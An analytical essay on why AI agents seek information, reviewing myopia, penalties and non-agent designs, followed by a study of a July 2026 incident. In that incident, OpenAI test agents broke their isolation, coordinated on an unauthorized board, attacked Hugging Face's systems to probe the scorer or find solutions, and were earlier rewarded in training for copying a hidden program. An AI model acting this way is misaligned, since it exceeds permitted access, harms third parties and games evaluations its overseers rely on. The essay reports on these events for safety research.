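One approach is to give an agent *myopic* goals, so that it cares only about its current step or task and has no reason to gather information for later use. But long tasks often require work that is useful only later. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to solve this by having an overseer approve each step according to how useful it looked for the future, while the agent cared only about the present step. In one simulated test, an ordinary agent learned to block a security camera with a box so that it could collect rewards it wasn't supposed to get, but the myopic agent didn't. The myopic agent's performance depends on the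 overseer's judgment, though, and if the overseer approves of gathering information, the agent again has a reason to do it.

Designers can also penalize observations. In the paperclip example, raising the penalty for each check from one millionth to one thousandth reduces the number of checks from 13 to 3. But the right penalty depends on the value of success. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the penalty would have to be 1,000 times as high to have the same effect. If the penalty is too high, the agent will act without information it needs, like an agent in the tiger problem that opens a door without listening.

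Deciding what to penalize is also hard, because almost any action can reveal information, even bumping into a wall. Penalizing some observations gives the agent more reason to use the others.

Limiting access has a similar side effect. In the grade-prediction example, Everitt and colleagues hide each applicant's high school to stop the program from responding to race. But hiding the school makes race worth knowing, which it wasn't before. If the program later got access to race, or to something closely related to it, the program would have a reason to use that information.

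Another idea is to build agents that stop when a result is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe by itself, because a satisficing agent could reach its target by building a more powerful agent that doesn't satisfice, and nothing in its goal would rule that out.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed building an AI that is not an agent. Their design, called Scientist AI, would produce theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own in the world. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm.

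More information would still make such a system more accurate, just as the grade-prediction program would do better if it could see the quality of each applicant's education. But the system has no action for getting that information and no goal that would make it take one. This protection disappears if someone lets the system choose its own experiments and trains it to make them as informative as possible.

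A prediction can also change the outcome. If many people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they will withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. A system rewarded for accuracy might therefore learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts, unless its training prevents this.

Finally, users could turn the predictor into an agent. They could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. When the goal depends on something uncertain, the answer will sometimes be to gather more information.

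## Agents that investigated their own test: the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent days trying to find out how the test was scored, although nobody had asked them to. While doing so, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. We would expect behavior like this if many goals favor information-seeking, but several other explanations would also account for it. The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems.

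### What the agents believed about the scorer

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters and submit it. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but some broke both limits. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

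Within hours of the board's first message, agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. They could have passed by submitting those answers, but they didn't because they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They had some reason to think so, since their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and they took the published paper on ExploitGym to describe such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check.

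A false belief had therefore made information about the scorer look very valuable. Submitting an answer would have tested the belief, but it also ended the agent's run, so the agent never learned whether it had passed.

### Whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer

The first public accounts gave a simpler motive. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had gone to extreme lengths to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in the company's datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent thought the site might host the test's reference solutions. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

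The main evidence for this account is the data the agents accessed. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, stored in five datasets.

Wijk and colleagues relied instead on what the agents wrote while reasoning. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

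| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

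The datasets can't settle the question, because a record of a solved task would interest both an agent that wanted the solution and one that wanted to see what the scorer accepts. But the agents could already produce the answers, so an answer key would have added little. A legitimate worked solution would have been more useful, though many agents were confident that none existed for their task. So Wijk and colleagues' account better explains why most agents joined.

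This explanation may fit the start of the search less well. On July 9, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test and asked whether anyone could get access, which is closer to looking for solutions. The 100 agents in the table joined two days later, when the attack was already under way, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it.

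### A memory that outlasted the agents

The message board let agents use observations they hadn't made themselves. About ten hours after it opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder posted its notes, and the new agent remarked that it could now skip an inspection the founder had already done. The board also survived the occasional resets of an agent's own memory to an earlier state.

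Agents pooled reports of those resets to work out what caused them. One early theory was that a shortage of computer memory caused the resets, but agents dropped it after others reported resets without a shortage. An agent that had seen only one reset could not have ruled this out. Pooling didn't always lead to good conclusions, though. One agent saw two large waves of resets, assumed that the next would follow after a similar interval, and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time.

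The scorer was the clearest example of something no agent could learn about alone, because it ran only after an agent had finished. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs ended. The first successful attempts showed little more than that the scorer had run. On July 11, after about a dozen other agents had offered help, one agent's message revealed a small detail of how the scorer started.

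Such an experiment could not help the agent that ran it, which would be gone before the result arrived, but it could help the group a lot. Suppose the agent gives up a 5% chance of passing, and the result raises the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each. The group loses 0.05 expected passes and gains five. Agents sometimes argued in roughly these terms. One pressed another to go through with a risky experiment, arguing that the second agent's chances were already ruined and the result could save hundreds.

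The agent that first proposed these experiments decided against such a trade. It had planned a more ambitious version for the end of its own run, but then estimated that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and called the experiment off minutes before submitting.

The board also had drawbacks like those of any large memory. The list of messages grew to 14 megabytes, so agents created separate mailboxes. Some agents began to sign their messages because impersonation was possible, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Mistakes also spread. The founder told its successor as a settled fact that the scorer was strict, and hundreds of agents then worked on a problem they didn't have.

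### Four explanations

The agents may have reasoned from their goal to the information it required. Their written reasoning often has this form, and the agent that weighed 5% against 20% came close to explicitly calculating the value of information. Agents with different tasks also wanted the same facts about the scorer, as we would expect if they were looking for information about shared means to their goals. But Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and simply hoped to find something interesting.

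Training may have made such behavior a habit. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by trying inputs and observing the outputs. It instead obtained the program and copied it, and training rewarded the copy. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it.

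The two explanations are compatible. Training on many tasks will tend to reward looking for information that helps with many of them, whether the agent learns a general way of reasoning or a fixed habit. The difference would show when the information is useless, because an agent that reasons well would stop looking and one with a habit might not.

Imitation accounts for much of the scale. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a success. One agent said it was carrying on partly because its peers were. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. We therefore can't count 700 participants as 700 independent decisions to seek information. But imitation doesn't explain how the behavior started. Agents had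 set up another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented mailboxes independently.

The last explanation is that many tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the explanation that agents were reasoning from their goal, because an agent that can solve its task properly has little use for knowledge of the scorer. It also fits a habit that appears when the expected tools fail.

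But unsolved tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. Some of the difference may come from having more time to find the board. It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate 30 to 40%, or at least 269 tasks. That is more than the 198 that no model has solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have produced correct answers to some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways.

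Impossible tasks probably best explain why agents began looking for another way to pass, and imitation probably best explains why so many ended up attacking the same company. The evidence doesn't show how much of the original search came from reasoning and how much from habit.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so the only evidence that it was a trained habit comes from OpenAI.

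The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation". The AI readers at first left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two datasets. The investigators noticed no case of the model misleading them, but could not rule it out. They said they could not have read everything themselves in the time available.

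A more specific problem affects the findings on motive. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. If the AI readers accepted the reasons agents wrote down, the table above shows only the agents' stated reasons. An agent that acted out of habit, or joined because others had, might still have written that it wanted to understand the scorer.

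### From one incident to a general tendency

The incident is good evidence that current AI systems can seek information on a large scale without being asked. A player told to win in ARC-AGI-3 has to explore, but the instructions in ExploitGym directed agents to one specified weakness. The agents also looked for ways to get information, since two-thirds of the 100 that joined wanted shared computers or login details.

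The incident is much weaker evidence about how common this behavior is. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority, at most 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more. OpenAI selected the records it gave the investigators, mostly by searching for agents that had used the board, so we don't know how many of the others took an interest in the scorer. Nearly all the agents the investigators studied were also copies of one model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test, so we can't tell from the incident whether agents with very different final goals would behave alike. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, which makes it less likely that the communication was peculiar to OpenAI's models.

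In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its public products. The behavior evidently depends heavily on the setting. But the tests changed the instructions and software together, so they don't show how much each contributed. They also measured break-ins, which an agent can avoid while still looking for information in permitted ways.

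An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could tell half the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents reasoning from their goal should then stop investigating the scorer, while agents following a habit might continue. Giving some agents only solvable tasks would test the effect of impossible ones, and keeping some off the board would test whether agents were imitating each other. Comparing the model before and after the training that rewarded probing would test for a learned habit.

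Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access even for its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and that it could take weeks or months.
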